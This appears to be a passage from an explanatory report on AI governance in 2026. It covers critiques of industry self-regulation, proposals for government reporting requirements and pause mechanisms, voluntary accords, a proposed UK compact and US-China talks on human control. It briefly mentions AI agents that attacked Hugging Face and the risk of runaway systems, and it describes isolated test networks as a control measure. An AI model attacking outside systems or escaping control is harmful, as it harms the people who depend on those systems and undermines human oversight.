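Common rules give power to whoever writes them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei called for slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that slowed everyone equally could preserve the leader's advantage, even if the leader proposed it sincerely.

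Governments could abuse such powers too. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, warn that badly designed rules might let a government slow every company except one it favoured. They still want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, because it would move faster than normal policymaking.

Their first priority is information. Companies use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and existing reporting laws either don't cover this use adequately or don't specify what companies must measure. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide spending between people and computers. These figures would give governments better data than counts of published papers for estimating how much progress research effort produces.

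Their second priority is being able to slow or stop the process. Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. Another proposal would require companies to run certain tests on networks with no outside connection. This isolation removes the first of the five conditions at the AI system's end, so it would protect every outside device, including those too old to repair. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have needed another way to reach it. The third priority is helping society adapt, with emergency plans, and tools that citizens can use to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

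So far, governments have mostly produced voluntary agreements and statements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

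Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said it should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The United States and China have endorsed human control in general terms. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of the need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human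 control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. As a more practical step, the two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help prevent either from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, have called for a bill, but the White House may resist it.
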